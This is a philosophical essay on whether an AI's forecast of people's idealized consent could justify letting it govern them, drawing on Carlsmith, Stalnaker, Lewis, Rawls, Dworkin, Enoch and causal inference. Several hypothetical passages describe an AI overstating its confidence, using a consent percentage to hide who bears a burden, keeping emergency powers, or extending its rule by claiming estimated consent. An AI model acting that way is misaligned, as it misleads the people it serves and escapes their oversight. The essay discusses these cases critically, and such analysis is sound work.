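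A similar limit would improve estimates of consent. Nora's acceptance would count only if it could be justified to someone she now trusts who had not gone through the same change. This excludes conversions that come from luck or charm. It doesn't help when acceptance and refusal can both be justified to that person, which is likely to be common for questions about how to be governed.

### Galaxy Joe and the puppies

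The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that we have no neutral way to choose among idealized versions of ourselves. He had been inclined to accept that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value. He then tried to imagine a fully informed version of himself, which he called galaxy Joe because it would need something like a galaxy-sized brain to hold all the relevant information.

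Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny flowing mirrors. He can't explain why in terms Carlsmith could understand, though he offers an analogy with abstract jazz. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, which he can already see the point of. Galaxy Joe says that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculously severe mistake. He may have seen something precious that Carlsmith can't see, or something may have gone wrong as he became a galaxy.

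More prediction would not tell Carlsmith which of these had happened. His example is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Suppose you are an altruist and know for certain that it would convert you too. You might call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterward you would say that it had opened your eyes. Predicting this perfectly doesn't settle whether your idealized self has read the book.

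If a robot's goal were written in a known place in its program, one could give the robot more knowledge and then check that the goal hadn't changed. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such place. Their wants, habits and principles are a tangle, and idealizing is meant to produce a coherent set of values from it. He therefore can't reject an idealization for changing a person's true values, because on this view the idealization determines what those values are.

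David Enoch, the philosopher Sobel was answering in 2009, had raised a related problem using the example of a watch. We charge a watch's battery because a charged watch follows the time more accurately. If the time were whatever the watch displayed, a weak battery could never make it wrong, and accuracy would give us no reason to charge it. Sobel answered that information lets people see what their options are really like. That is a reason to prefer informed wants to ignorant ones, but it doesn't determine the order in which people should learn things, or how they should settle conflicts between two things they want for their own sake.

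Carlsmith considers how one might pick the right procedure. One option is to look for a procedure that is best for everybody, whatever they think of it. Full information is the most promising candidate, but he thinks the order of learning may matter, as it often does in ordinary life. For example, a man might meet a woman who loves the Stoics and follow her to Delaware, where he reads Seneca and befriends libertarians. If he had met somebody else first, he might have read all the same books by the age of 60 but become a different person.

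One could also follow each person's own present views about how to reflect. This respects the person, but people are often torn about how to reflect, and their answers might vary with the weather or the last book they read. It also treats their present views about reflection as beyond criticism, even though some people would choose a procedure that made their ignorance permanent.

Asking instead which procedure the idealized person would choose is circular, because we need a procedure to determine who that person is. Carlsmith compares it to telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to hold a vote under the best rule. A procedure also isn't justified just because the person it produces would approve of it, since successful brainwashing would pass that test. A more careful version sensibly rules out sudden leaps by moving in small steps, with the person at each stage approving the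 next. But two paths made up entirely of approved steps could still lead from the same person to different idealized versions of them.

How much indeterminacy this produces depends on how often the paths diverge. Carlsmith calls this an empirical question and allows that they might converge, but he guesses that individual reflection is fairly sensitive to where it starts. No one has tested this by having the same person reflect for fifty years twice. Carlsmith also thinks some choices would still be mistakes. Few if any of the people he could plausibly become would want to maximize the amount of helium or eat as many bricks as possible, so spending his savings on bricks for dinner would be a mistake according to any of them.

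### Letting the selves vote, or choosing among them

One reply accepts that a person has many idealized selves and lets them bargain and vote. It adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that people unsure which moral theory is true should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates. For a single person, an AI would model many versions of Nora, starting from different ages and following different paths, to serve as the delegates. This gives Sobel's conflicting voices a way to reach a decision. It also avoids the amnesia, since no delegate has to live every life.

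Someone must still choose the delegates. If most of the possible paths would drive Nora mad, most delegates drawn at random would be mad. Delegates may also misjudge lives that none of them has led, or look after their own interests, for example by prolonging the debate so that they continue to exist. They may not understand one another, even though they all began as the same person. Idealized versions of one committed environmentalist might include a marine biologist and an eco-terrorist, each horrified by the other.

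The result also depends on the voting rule. Suppose 100 idealized Noras choose among an AI that governs, an AI that only advises, and no AI. Forty rank them in that order. Thirty-five rank no AI first, the advising AI second and the governing AI last. The other 25 rank the advising AI first, no AI second and the governing AI last.

If the option with the most first choices wins, the AI governs, with 40 votes against 35 for no AI and 25 for the adviser. If there is a runoff between the top two, the adviser drops out, its 25 supporters switch to no AI, and no AI wins by 60 to 40. If the winner must beat each of the other options head to head, the adviser wins, by 60 to 40 against the governing AI and 65 to 35 against no AI. Each rule is in use or has serious defenders, and each gives a different answer to what Nora would choose.

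The parliamentary version of CEV was offered as a practical method for an AI, not as a definition of what is good for somebody. It may be reasonable as a method, but its decision is a poor basis for saying that Nora would have consented to something unless we add which rule produced it. Some facts about these delegates don't depend on the rule. Sixty of them prefer either alternative to being governed by the AI, so an official who cited the 40 first choices as Nora's consent would mislead her.

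Another reply is that deciding what to do is partly deciding who to be, and that an idealized self has no authority until the actual self grants it. Carlsmith ends up close to this position. He imagines copies of himself founding a civilization, exploring ideas he will never have, and reporting back on what they value. He would trust them a good deal at first and less as they became more alien, but he treats them as advisers and thinks it is up to him whether to listen. When a friend worried that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self.

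One objection is that the actual self is ignorant, which was the reason for idealizing. Nora might choose an adviser who flatters her or never asks her to reconsider anything. Defenders can answer that she has to choose from some standpoint, and her actual one is the only one she can occupy. That is true, but she could still choose badly, so we can no longer hope that idealized consent would correct her mistakes automatically.

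If Nora gives one idealized self its authority by choosing it, then before she chooses, there is no fact for an AI to discover about which idealized self speaks for her. The AI could predict her choice, and anyone could check that prediction by asking her. Her answer would be actual consent to taking a certain kind of advice, but a government would still need to establish that she had agreed to be ruled by it.

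### What would make "she would accept" true

The question of whether Nora would accept may have no answer. That depends partly on how "would" conditionals work, and two accounts from the philosophy of language give different results. The easiest way to compare them is to ask whether a coin that somebody kept in their pocket would have landed heads if they had tossed it.

Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that a sentence of this kind is about one possible situation, the one where the coin is tossed that is otherwise most like the real world. If heads and tails are the only possible results, the coin lands one way or the other in any such situation, so "either it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" is true. When several situations are equally similar to the real world, nothing selects one of them. Stalnaker says it is then indeterminate which half of the sentence is true,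 but the whole sentence is still true.

In his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, David Lewis set a stricter condition. Roughly, "it would have landed heads" is true only if the coin lands heads in all the most similar situations. If it lands heads in some and tails in others, then "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false, but it is true that the coin might have landed either way.

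For Nora, the equally similar situations are the admissible reflection paths, those that meet whatever standard of good reflection the claim assumes. If she accepts on every one of them, Stalnaker and Lewis agree that she would accept. If she accepts on some and refuses on others, Stalnaker holds that she would either accept or refuse, but that it is indeterminate which. Lewis holds that the claim that she would accept and the claim that she would refuse are both false.

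The difference can matter to somebody claiming a mandate. Suppose a government establishes that it is not true that Nora would refuse. On Lewis's account, it can't conclude that she would accept, because both claims may be false. On Stalnaker's account, it could conclude this if "she would refuse" were determinately false, but in a mixed case that claim is only indeterminate. On both accounts, the government has to show that she accepts along every admissible path, not just one.

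A forecaster could instead say that if Nora reflected, there would be a 70 percent chance of her accepting. Both accounts allow that sentence to be true, and it is a reasonable way to express the unpredictability that Yudkowsky calls spread. But it describes how her acceptances and refusals are distributed, and a 70 percent chance that she would agree differs even from hypothetical agreement.

Michael Dummett asked what could make such sentences true. In his 1959 paper "Truth" he imagined a man called Jones, now dead, who never encountered danger. To call Jones brave is to say that if he had been in danger, he would have acted bravely. Dummett thought that a sentence like this can be true only if some other fact about Jones makes it true, such as how he behaved in other circumstances. If there is no such fact to find, however long we search, then someone who still insists that Jones must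 have been either brave or not brave is relying on a hidden mechanism of character, or on something that only God knows.

A modern reader might look for that fact in Jones's brain, and sometimes it would be there. If his brain was such that he would have run from every danger, he was not brave. But suppose he would have stood firm in battle beside his friends and run from a fire when alone, and would have faced a mugger after a good night's sleep but not after a bad one. A complete brain scan might reveal all of this, leaving nothing more to discover about Jones, and the question of whether he was brave would still have no clear answer.

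Fred's preference for box B is an easier case. His wish for the diamond and the diamond's location determine that preference, even if he died before anyone opened the boxes. The views Nora would hold after fifty years of reflection on being governed by an AI may be more like Jones's courage, because they may depend on things that nothing about her present self determines.

One can reject Dummett's demand. Followers of the sixteenth-century theologian Luis de Molina hold that God knows what every free person would do in every situation, even where nothing in the person's nature settles it. If they are right, premise 1 may be true, since Nora's reflection would have a definite result. But only God could know that result, so it would not help anyone check an estimate. Their view also leaves open which way of reflecting Nora should follow.

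### A hundred people and the claims that survive

Some claims about idealized consent are still determinate. Suppose 100 people are asked about a proposal, and we know how each would respond on every admissible path. Sixty accept on all paths, 15 accept on none, and 25 accept on some and refuse on others.

"At least 60 would accept" is then determinately true, because no choice of paths gives a lower number. "More than 85 would accept" is determinately false, because 15 refuse whatever happens. The total is between 60 and 85, depending on which paths the other 25 take. On Stalnaker's account, "exactly 80 would accept" may be neither determinately true nor determinately false, since it is true if 20 of the 25 take paths that lead to acceptance and false otherwise. On Lewis's account, it is false if the total varies from path to path. "Some number other than 80 would accept" is then also false,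 provided 80 is one of the possible totals.

Whether the proposal has a mandate then depends heavily on the required level of support. It passes on every path if the rule is a simple majority and fails on every path if the rule is 90 percent. If the rule is two thirds, or 67 of the 100 people, there may be no answer. A critic and a defender could agree about every fact in the example and still disagree about whether the proposal had passed, because each could name paths on which they were right.

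It would also be misleading to report only that 15 people would refuse. Readers would conclude that the other 85 would consent, but only 60 would do so whichever path they take.

The answers of the 25 may depend on one another. If they all follow the same leader, the total is either 60 or 85, so "exactly 80" is determinately false. If they belong to two rival camps of 13 and 12, and on every path one camp accepts and the other refuses, the total is always 72 or 73. "At least 67 would accept" is then determinately true, although nobody can say which members of the two camps would accept. A claim about a population can therefore be determinately true or false even when claims about many of its members are not.

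If we can say how much weight each path deserves, we can also say how close an unsettled claim is to being true on every path. Suppose that each of the 25 accepts on half of their paths, independently of the others, and that all the paths count equally. "At least 67 would accept" is then true on about 99.3 percent of the combinations, and "exactly 80 would accept" on about 0.16 percent. Neither claim is settled, but it would be a mistake to treat them alike. If the 25 all follow the same leader, who accepts on half of the paths, "at least 67 would accept" is true on only 50 percent. These percentages depend on counting the paths equally, and so far nobody has a principled way to weigh a life of reading against a life of travel.

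In Yudkowsky's illustration, an AI is 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree. If the figures for humanity resembled those in the earlier example, the facts would leave open a wider range, from 60 to 85 percent, depending on how people reflected. The AI could be so confident in the narrower range only if it had settled on one path of reflection, or had averaged over many paths with weights it chose itself. It would be more honest to report the wider range and add a margin for the AI's ignorance about who belongs in which group.

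These numbers all depend on which paths are admissible. Excluding paths can only make more claims determinate, and someone who admits only one path will get an exact answer to every question. Admitting more paths can only shrink the groups of 60 and 15. If brainwashing counted as reflection, nearly everyone might belong to the group that could go either way. An estimator who wants a firm majority therefore has a motive to define good reflection strictly, and an opponent has a motive to define it loosely.

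The two sides can test a claim by checking whether it holds on both of their lists. Suppose the opponent adds a decade of living without AI to the list of paths, and 12 of the 60 refuse after taking that path. If everybody is still free to take a different path from their neighbors, the range becomes 48 to 85, and the claim that a majority would accept is no longer determinately true. The claim that at least 45 would accept holds on both lists, so the two sides can agree on it without settling whether the decade belongs on the list.

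## The views that a mandate should not rest on a forecast of consent

Suppose a critic and a defender of AI government agree that at least 60 of 100 people would accept it no matter how they reflected on it. The critic can still ask why that gives the AI authority over the other 40, or even over the 60, none of whom has accepted anything yet. This question challenges premise 6 of the argument for unverifiability, that verifying a mandate is the same task as verifying the estimate behind it. Some philosophers think the reasons for a rule justify it, so nobody needs the estimate. Others think only people's actual agreement can authorize anyone to rule them. A more recent proposal is to set the estimate aside and hold an AI to standards people can test now.

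### Agreement as an argument about reasons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing their own talents, tastes or convictions. He argued that self-interested people in this "original position" would choose the most extensive political liberty that everyone could share and allow inequalities only where these benefited the worst-off.

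Rawls stipulated what people in the original position know and want, so there is nothing more to find out about them. The fact that nobody has ever been in that position therefore doesn't cause the trouble that the missing idealized Nora causes. Some critics think that only people who are cautious by temperament would choose his principles. A poll couldn't settle this, because it depends on whether gambling would be rational for someone with the knowledge and aims Rawls stipulated. Similarly, whether White can force checkmate in three moves depends on the rules and the position, and surveying a thousand players would provide at best a clue.

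T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), asked whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, supposing that everyone wants principles that others with the same aim could also accept. To apply his test, one compares individuals' objections to the principle with individuals' objections to the alternatives. People might accept a principle they have excellent reason to reject, or refuse one they have no good reason to reject.

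### The hill district and the swimming pools

Imagine a town of 1,000 people that lets an AI ration water during a drought. One plan is to cut off the hill district, where 180 people live, for a month, because pumping water uphill costs the most. The AI estimates that 82 percent of the town would accept this plan after long reflection. Suppose the estimate is right, and the 82 percent are the 820 people lower down, who would keep their water and would still think the saving worthwhile.

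The town could instead leave every household without water for one day a week. That would be at worst a nuisance, whereas the first plan would leave the hill residents without running water for a month. They can reasonably reject the first plan, since the alternative burdens nobody nearly as badly. They could still do so if a higher percentage of the town accepted it. If only ten people lived on the hill, 99 percent of the town might accept the plan, but each of the ten would have the same objection.

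Suppose that 82 percent would also accept the rotating plan, and that the 180 who would refuse own swimming pools and want to top them up every day. Their objection is too weak to outweigh a month without water for somebody else, so nobody could reasonably reject this plan, even though 180 people would. The estimate is 82 percent for both plans, although only the rotating plan is fair.

If the AI presented the 82 percent forecast to the hill residents as though it showed that they had no reasonable objection, it would hide who bears the burden and what else the town could have done. It would also make the decision harder to challenge. A resident who hears that pumping uphill costs too much can ask to see the bills or suggest the rotating plan. A resident who hears only the percentage can dispute the forecast but can't show that it is wrong, and in this case it is right.

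The AI might claim instead that 100 percent of reasonable people would accept the plan. If it counts people as reasonable only if they accept whatever nobody could reasonably reject, it must first judge the objections to the plan, and the percentage adds nothing to that judgment. If it defines "reasonable" another way, the claim is again a forecast of consent.

A forecast could still serve as evidence about reasons. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives the example of people who ask what Jesus would do. They can treat the answer as evidence of what is right without thinking that Jesus's choice makes it right. If wiser people are better at noticing good objections, a forecast that 18 percent of them would refuse is a good reason to find out why. Once the town knows the objection, it can judge it on its merits.

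People disagree about which objections are reasonable, which makes this approach difficult to apply. The water plans are an easy case. But if the question is whether an AI should govern, one person objects to losing self-government and another objects to allowing wars that the AI would have prevented, and there is no scoring rule for comparing these objections. The theorist may seem to have replaced an uncheckable forecast with a judgment that can't be checked either.

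Dworkin, in *The Original Position*, showed how much the outcome of a hypothetical choice can depend on how the theorist sets it up. The people in Rawls's thought experiment choose cautiously because they don't know their own talents, but real people who know they are talented might prefer riskier principles. If those principles are obviously unfair, Rawls could have rejected them for that reason, without the imaginary choice. If they aren't, it is unclear why real people should be bound by what they would choose in ignorance.

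Rawls answered that the conditions of the original position are ones "we do in fact accept" or could be persuaded to accept by philosophical argument. He also tested principles against judgments people already hold confidently, such as that slavery is unjust, and revised the principle or the judgment, whichever seemed weaker, until the two were consistent. This connects the argument to the convictions of living people, though two people could follow the method carefully and still reach different principles.

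Giving reasons instead of a forecast of consent is still an improvement. Dworkin found what he thought was the weak step in Rawls's argument by reading it, without needing to observe a hypothetical choice, and Rawls's defenders can answer him in the same way. Critics can publicly refute a government's reasons for its authority, but if the government cites only an estimate of idealized consent, it can always reply that they haven't reflected for long enough.

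### Why a hypothetical agreement does not bind anyone

Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, meaning that it adds nothing to the reasons people would have had for signing. By contrast, your signature on a real contract is a strong reason to hold you to the bargain, even if you miscalculated your own interests when you signed.

Suppose you are playing poker and find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. The other player wants to throw the hand in, but you refuse because you know you are about to win. He says you would have agreed to throw it in if anyone had raised the problem before the game. Dworkin thinks this is only a vivid way of saying that throwing the hand in is fair. If you could show that it was unfair, you would not also have to answer for breaking an agreement.

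In another of his examples, you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because you didn't know its value. On Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. A court shouldn't force you to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed to on Monday.

A defender of idealized consent could object that the hypothetical seller in this example knows less than the real one, when an idealized seller should know more. So suppose instead that the painting is a forgery, that only the buyer knows this, and that you would gladly take $100 if you knew it too. The hypothetical seller is now a better guide to your interests, but the buyer still can't take the painting and leave $100 on the table. He can show you the evidence and make an offer, and you can turn it down, even if that is foolish, because the painting is yours.

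Dworkin allows one kind of exception. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may ask whether he would consent to a transfusion if he were awake. If there is every reason to think he would, that helps to justify the transfusion, even if the man later converts to a religion that forbids it and condemns the doctor. He was already inclined to consent when the doctor had to decide, so he lost nothing by not being consulted. Most of the people whom an AI would govern are awake and can be consulted, and some of them already refuse.

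### The needle, the faith and the salt

Enoch agrees with Dworkin that hypothetical consent doesn't matter in some cases, but thinks it does in others. His test is to ask why real consent matters in a given case, and then whether hypothetical consent could serve the same purpose. Water that would have been there under other conditions doesn't help a thirsty person, but hypothetical consent can serve some of the purposes of real consent.

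Enoch compares two unconscious patients who need blood but would refuse a transfusion if awake. The man is afraid of needles, and the woman's religion, Christian Science in Enoch's example, forbids transfusions. Enoch thinks that the doctor may treat the man, but that treating the woman is at least more troubling. The man may see his fear as a nuisance he would like to be rid of, whereas the woman identifies with her faith, so treating her against it is a kind of assault on her self. Enoch calls the value at stake nonalienation, which is roughly being able to live by the commitments one regards as one's own. Hypothetical consent can protect this value if the imagined conditions bring out a person's deep commitments and filter out things like the fear of needles.

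Idealized consent assumes different conditions. Enoch supposes that if the two patients were rational, the man would lose his fear and the woman would lose her faith. If the doctor asked only whether improved versions of them would consent, the answer would be yes for both, and the difference between them would disappear. So his defence supports modest idealization, but the more an idealization changes what people care about, the less the defence supports an estimate based on it.

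Enoch also has to answer a version of the poker objection. A patient would consent because she wants to live, so perhaps her wish to live justifies the transfusion and her hypothetical consent adds nothing. He replies that a substance's solubility in water can explain a biological effect even though several different physical structures could make it soluble. Similarly, the patient might accept blood because she fears death, loves her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper, but the doctor needs to know only that she would accept. Enoch finds this plausible when the question is what she would accept if she were conscious or knew some particular fact. He is more doubtful when the question is what she would accept if she were rational, because then we may already be asking whether there are good reasons to consent.

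Consent also protects what Enoch calls sovereignty, having the last say over something. His daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments is at risk, but if he insists, the decision is his. She could not justify refusing by saying that he would decide differently under better conditions.

Enoch's defense therefore doesn't extend to rule over a population. He thinks political authority is centrally about sovereignty, and he calls accounts that base it on hypothetical consent "hopeless". In his view, a dictatorship that gives people no say is still a dictatorship even if it fits everyone's deep commitments, though he concedes that the fit would count in its favor. An accurate estimate of idealized consent could be some evidence that government by an AI would suit people, but it wouldn't give the AI any right to govern them.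 Enoch relies largely on how ludicrous the opposite view seems to him, so his argument may not persuade someone who cares only about how well people are governed.

Enoch takes an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil that suggests a further problem. A colleague would lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Likewise, an idealized Nora might accept government by an AI for herself and still object to its governing the actual Nora, who has refused. An AI that accurately predicted only what she would accept for herself would have predicted the wrong thing, because it would not know whether she would object to its governing the actual Nora.

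### Governments that nobody signed up for

If only actual consent can authorize a government, most existing governments seem to lack authority too, since most people have never agreed to theirs. Some philosophers accept that conclusion. A less drastic reply is that people can have a say without formally consenting. Enoch objects to the dictatorship because its subjects have no say, and people who can vote a government out do have one. People can also investigate whether an AI's subjects could dismiss it.

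Actual consent has faults too. Enoch (2020) starts *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* from the position that consent is both extremely important and often suspicious. One reason for suspicion is that people adapt their wants to what they can get. Citizens who had grown up under an AI might vote to keep it because they had never learned to run anything themselves. This is a good reason to doubt their vote, but a forecast by the same AI would be hardly less suspicious. Giving citizens more information, real alternatives and a chance to vote again would help more than the forecast.

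Emergencies are harder, because there may be no time to ask. In one of Enoch's examples, a man is about to step onto an unstable bridge, and you hold him back because you share no language and the interpreter hasn't arrived. An AI might say that humanity is in a similar position. But the example justifies holding the man back only until the interpreter arrives, so at most it supports temporary powers.

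Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes a similar arrangement in Rome, where the Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the system worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than the people around him and would have faced consequences for staying on. When such pressures weaken, emergency powers tend to become permanent. An AI far more capable than its subjects might face no such pressure, and it would also be best placed to judge whether the emergency was over.

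### A floor of testable conditions

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a machine learning workshop paper, propose a different target for AI. They mainly oppose training AI to satisfy the combined preferences of real people, because such preferences often reward flattery, falsehood and corruption. They also object to CEV because it requires solving the whole problem of extrapolating people's volition.

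They would require every AI to meet a minimum standard, or "floor", of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The goal is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. The other three limit how the AI may pursue that goal, so it can't lie to get a better result. If it can't help within those limits, it can refuse. Above the floor, it should adapt to local customs and to reasonable differences in values, such as how much grown children owe their parents.

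Kazeev and Phan suggest a test for each requirement. Researchers can score factual accuracy by comparing forecasts with what happened. They can judge competence by outcomes specified in advance, such as whether a business plan produced a working business. To test honesty, they can ask the same question in many ways and check whether an AI's stated confidence matches its model's internal probabilities. Benchmarks for institutions are meant to measure lawfulness, or whether rules apply predictably and impersonally.

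They say that accuracy and competence are already part of CEV, since nobody can extrapolate what people would want "if we knew more" without getting facts right. People can test those abilities today, although they can't test the extrapolation. Honesty is different, because an extrapolation might imply that wiser people would approve of a kind lie. An AI that followed CEV would then tell the lie, but the floor would forbid it.

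The floor would make some abuses of an estimate easier to catch. If an AI said it was 99 percent confident that people would accept its rule when its own model gave 60 percent, it would fail the honesty test. But an AI that accurately reported a mistaken model's estimate would pass, and the accuracy test can't score a forecast like this one.

Kazeev and Phan propose a standard for training AI, not a basis for letting it rule, and the floor couldn't provide such a basis. Requiring an AI to be lawful would forbid it from seizing power illegally, but might not stop a legislature from handing it power legally. The result could be a competent, accurate, honest and law-abiding dictatorship. Competence is also harder to test in a government than in a business plan. The user's goal determines what counts as success for a business plan, but citizens want different things, and somebody has to decide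 whose goals the government should be measured by.

One objection is that the floor is a product of Western Enlightenment culture. Kazeev and Phan admit that any defence they give comes from some tradition, but answer that people can test each item against something other than popular opinion, wherever the idea came from. This is convincing for factual accuracy, since a false statement about vaccination rates is false everywhere, but less convincing as a reason to rank these four standards above loyalty or mercy. They add that AI developers already accept the standards in practice, but developers are a small fraction of the people affected. They also suggest publishing the floor in successive versions that affected communities could challenge. This is a better answer because it would give actual people a say.

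The floor also doesn't directly address how an AI changes what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes conditions on that influence, including that people's wants remain coherent and grounded in evidence, that people be protected from manipulation, and that they endorse the changes on reflection. Protection from manipulation would matter a great deal to any later vote on the AI. But the endorsement condition is easy to check only if it means asking people. Predicting what they would endorse after ideal reflection would be another estimate of idealized consent.

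### When citizens cannot follow the ruler's reasoning

The case made so far for giving reasons instead of forecasts depends on people being able to understand the reasons. In Rawls's account of legitimate government, a government may use its power only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and it owes them justifications they can follow. Rost examines what happens to this last requirement when the ruler is a superintelligence.

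Rost considers a fairly favorable case. The AI has a limited job, such as checking whether countries are keeping a treaty. It at least tries to do that job, human institutions have the legal power to override it, and they must renew its authority periodically.

Citizens might be unable to follow such an AI's reasoning because it is opaque, meaning that they can't see it. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again, even though the company that made it kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and said that its estimates could inform a sentence but not determine one. COMPAS was not beyond human understanding, and the company could have made it much less opaque by publishing the method.

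Reasoning can also be incomprehensible, even to people with full access to it. A diligent reader can get through a judge's 200-page opinion, but no amount of diligence will be enough if a superintelligence governs well because it thinks in ways that humans can't. Rost expects this, since forcing the AI to reason only in human terms would remove the advantage that led people to put it in charge. The hill residents would then be no better off with the AI's reasons than with its percentage.

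People might instead judge the AI by its results. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and they need only assess its record to judge whether it does. Rost regards this as the most promising route but sees two problems. A powerful AI would change so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it, and it might shape the statistics people use to judge it. Even an excellent record might show only that the AI was a good adviser. The philosopher David Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer that someone should be the boss because they are an expert.

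Rost also argues that the ordinary safeguards would fail together. If a central bank explains itself poorly, legislators can still question its governor, have their own economists check inflation against the target, and replace the leadership. But if nobody can independently judge the AI's performance, publishing its reasoning, questioning it and penalizing it all become much less useful.

One might object that Rost guaranteed the result by applying standards designed for human governments to something defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing well on accountability and COMPAS doing badly on legitimacy. This shows that the standards can distinguish between institutions, but people run all those institutions, so it doesn't show that a superintelligence could ever pass. Rost's better reply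 is to state openly the assumption that these standards apply to a superintelligence, and to ask whether each failure is the fault of the AI or of the theory. Rost doesn't claim to know what should replace public justification if the theory is at fault.

A more hopeful objection is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Chemists can test a catalyst that an AI designed even if they don't know how it found the design, and the townspeople can count their dry days without understanding the AI's model of the reservoir. People could therefore accept help from an AI they don't understand wherever they can test the results themselves. Rost similarly suggests restricting a governing AI to areas where people can assess the outcomes. Under that restriction, an AI could not take over another area merely by estimating that people would consent to it on reflection.

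## Whether success with people who can be asked supports claims about people who cannot

Suppose people let an AI govern only where they can test its results. It repeatedly forecasts what people will think of a proposal after a weekend of reading, and is nearly always right. It then estimates what they would think after long reflection, which nobody can test. Anyone who trusts this estimate because of the AI's record is relying on a transfer assumption, which is that a method that is accurate where people can check its answers stays accurate where they can't.

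Hoang (2020), in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, is fairly optimistic about learning what more thoughtful versions of people would want. He calls this "(mostly) a prediction problem" and says that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, seems able to handle it. Statisticians do estimate outcomes that never happened, and medical trials depend on those estimates being good.

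### What a coin toss can recover

*Problem of causal inference*, a section of a statistics textbook, gives the example of a patient called Joyce, who would live another four years with the standard treatment but only one year with a new surgery. Choosing the surgery would therefore shorten her life by three years. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors never learn how long she would have lived after the surgery. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person, so nobody can observe the treatment's effect on that person.

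We can observe a person as she is, but not as she would be after reflecting. Medical trials have the same kind of gap, because we can't observe how a treated patient would have done without the treatment. Trials can still verify that a medicine works, so this gap alone doesn't make claims about idealized consent unverifiable.

Medicine gets around the problem by giving up on Joyce and asking about the average patient. Write Yₜ for a patient's outcome with the surgery and Y꜀ for the outcome without it. With E standing for the average over all patients, the average effect is

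E(Yₜ − Y꜀) = E(Yₜ) − E(Y꜀).

The left side calls for both outcomes from every patient. The right side needs only two averages, and these can come from different patients.

It matters how researchers decide who gets which treatment. If surgeons operate only on the fittest patients, those patients may outlive the others even if the surgery shortens their lives. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether each of 1,000 patients has the surgery or the standard treatment. The result of the toss doesn't depend on age, fitness or anything else about the patient, including things nobody has measured. The 500 or so who have the surgery are therefore a random sample of the 1,000, and their average survival is a good estimate of what the average would have been if all 1,000 had had it. The same is true of the patients who get the standard treatment. The difference between the two averages estimates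 the surgery's average effect, and a larger trial makes that estimate more precise.

This works because some people actually have the surgery. Holland requires that each person be "potentially exposable" to every treatment in the comparison. Settling a claim of idealized consent this way would require ideal reflection as the treatment, and nobody has ever had it, so everyone alive is in the comparison group. Surveys can estimate E(Y꜀), the share of people who accept a proposal now, as precisely as researchers want, but there are no observations for E(Yₜ), the share who would accept it after ideal reflection. A trial is also missing half of the outcomes, but they are missing at random because a coin flip assigns the treatment. Simulated people can't supply the missing observations, because their answers are estimates too.

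CEV adds the further difficulty that there is only one case. A trial compares many patients and normally assumes that one patient's surgery doesn't affect another's survival. In CEV everybody reflects together, so humanity as a whole is equivalent to a single patient.

Holland also describes a way to learn about a single case, which he calls the scientific solution. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. This assumes that the light doesn't come on by itself. Nobody can test that assumption for the moment in question, but Holland says that science has progressed very far by making assumptions like it. A defender of idealized consent can reasonably ask why the transfer assumption should meet a higher standard. One answer is that we can test the assumption about the light in almost identical cases, by leaving the switch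 alone for an evening and watching. The closest observable cases to ideal reflection are people who have studied a question for weeks or months, and those cases may not be close at all.

### Forty, fifty, fifty-five

People can at least reflect briefly, so researchers could have them reflect for increasing lengths of time and look for a trend. Suppose that 500 randomly chosen people study a proposal for government by an AI. At the start, 40 percent accept it. That rises to 50 percent after one month of study and 55 percent after two.

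The gains so far are 10 points and 5 points. If each gain is half the last (the halving rule), the next ones are 2.5 and 1.25, and support levels off at 60 percent because all the gains add up to 20 points. But the first two gains also fit the sequence 10/1, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on. If the gains follow that sequence (the harmonic rule, named after the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), support reaches 80 percent after 31 months.

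| Months of study | Support under the halving rule | Support under the harmonic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 58.3% |
| 6 | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| 12 | 60.0% | 71.0% |
| 31 | 60.0% | 80.3% |

An AI that used the halving rule and an AI that used the harmonic rule would both have perfect records after two months, but they would disagree by 20 points about the third year.

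Another month of study would hardly help distinguish the two rules. Their predictions for the third month are 57.5 and 58.3 percent, and a survey of 500 people has a margin of error of about 4.3 points. Shrinking the margin to the size of the gap between the predictions would take about 13,500 people. Hoang is right that Bayes' rule applies to the problem, but here it would barely change an observer's initial opinion. If the observer considers the two rules equally likely and the third survey finds 58 percent, the probability of the harmonic rule rises from 50 percent to about 50.4 percent.

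A longer study would do much better, because after a year the predictions are 60 and 71 percent, and 500 people are plenty to tell those apart. Asking real people therefore eliminates some rules, but others always remain. If support is 60 percent after a year, that fits the halving rule. It also fits a rule on which support stays at 60 percent for ten years and then collapses, because people take that long to notice some drawback.

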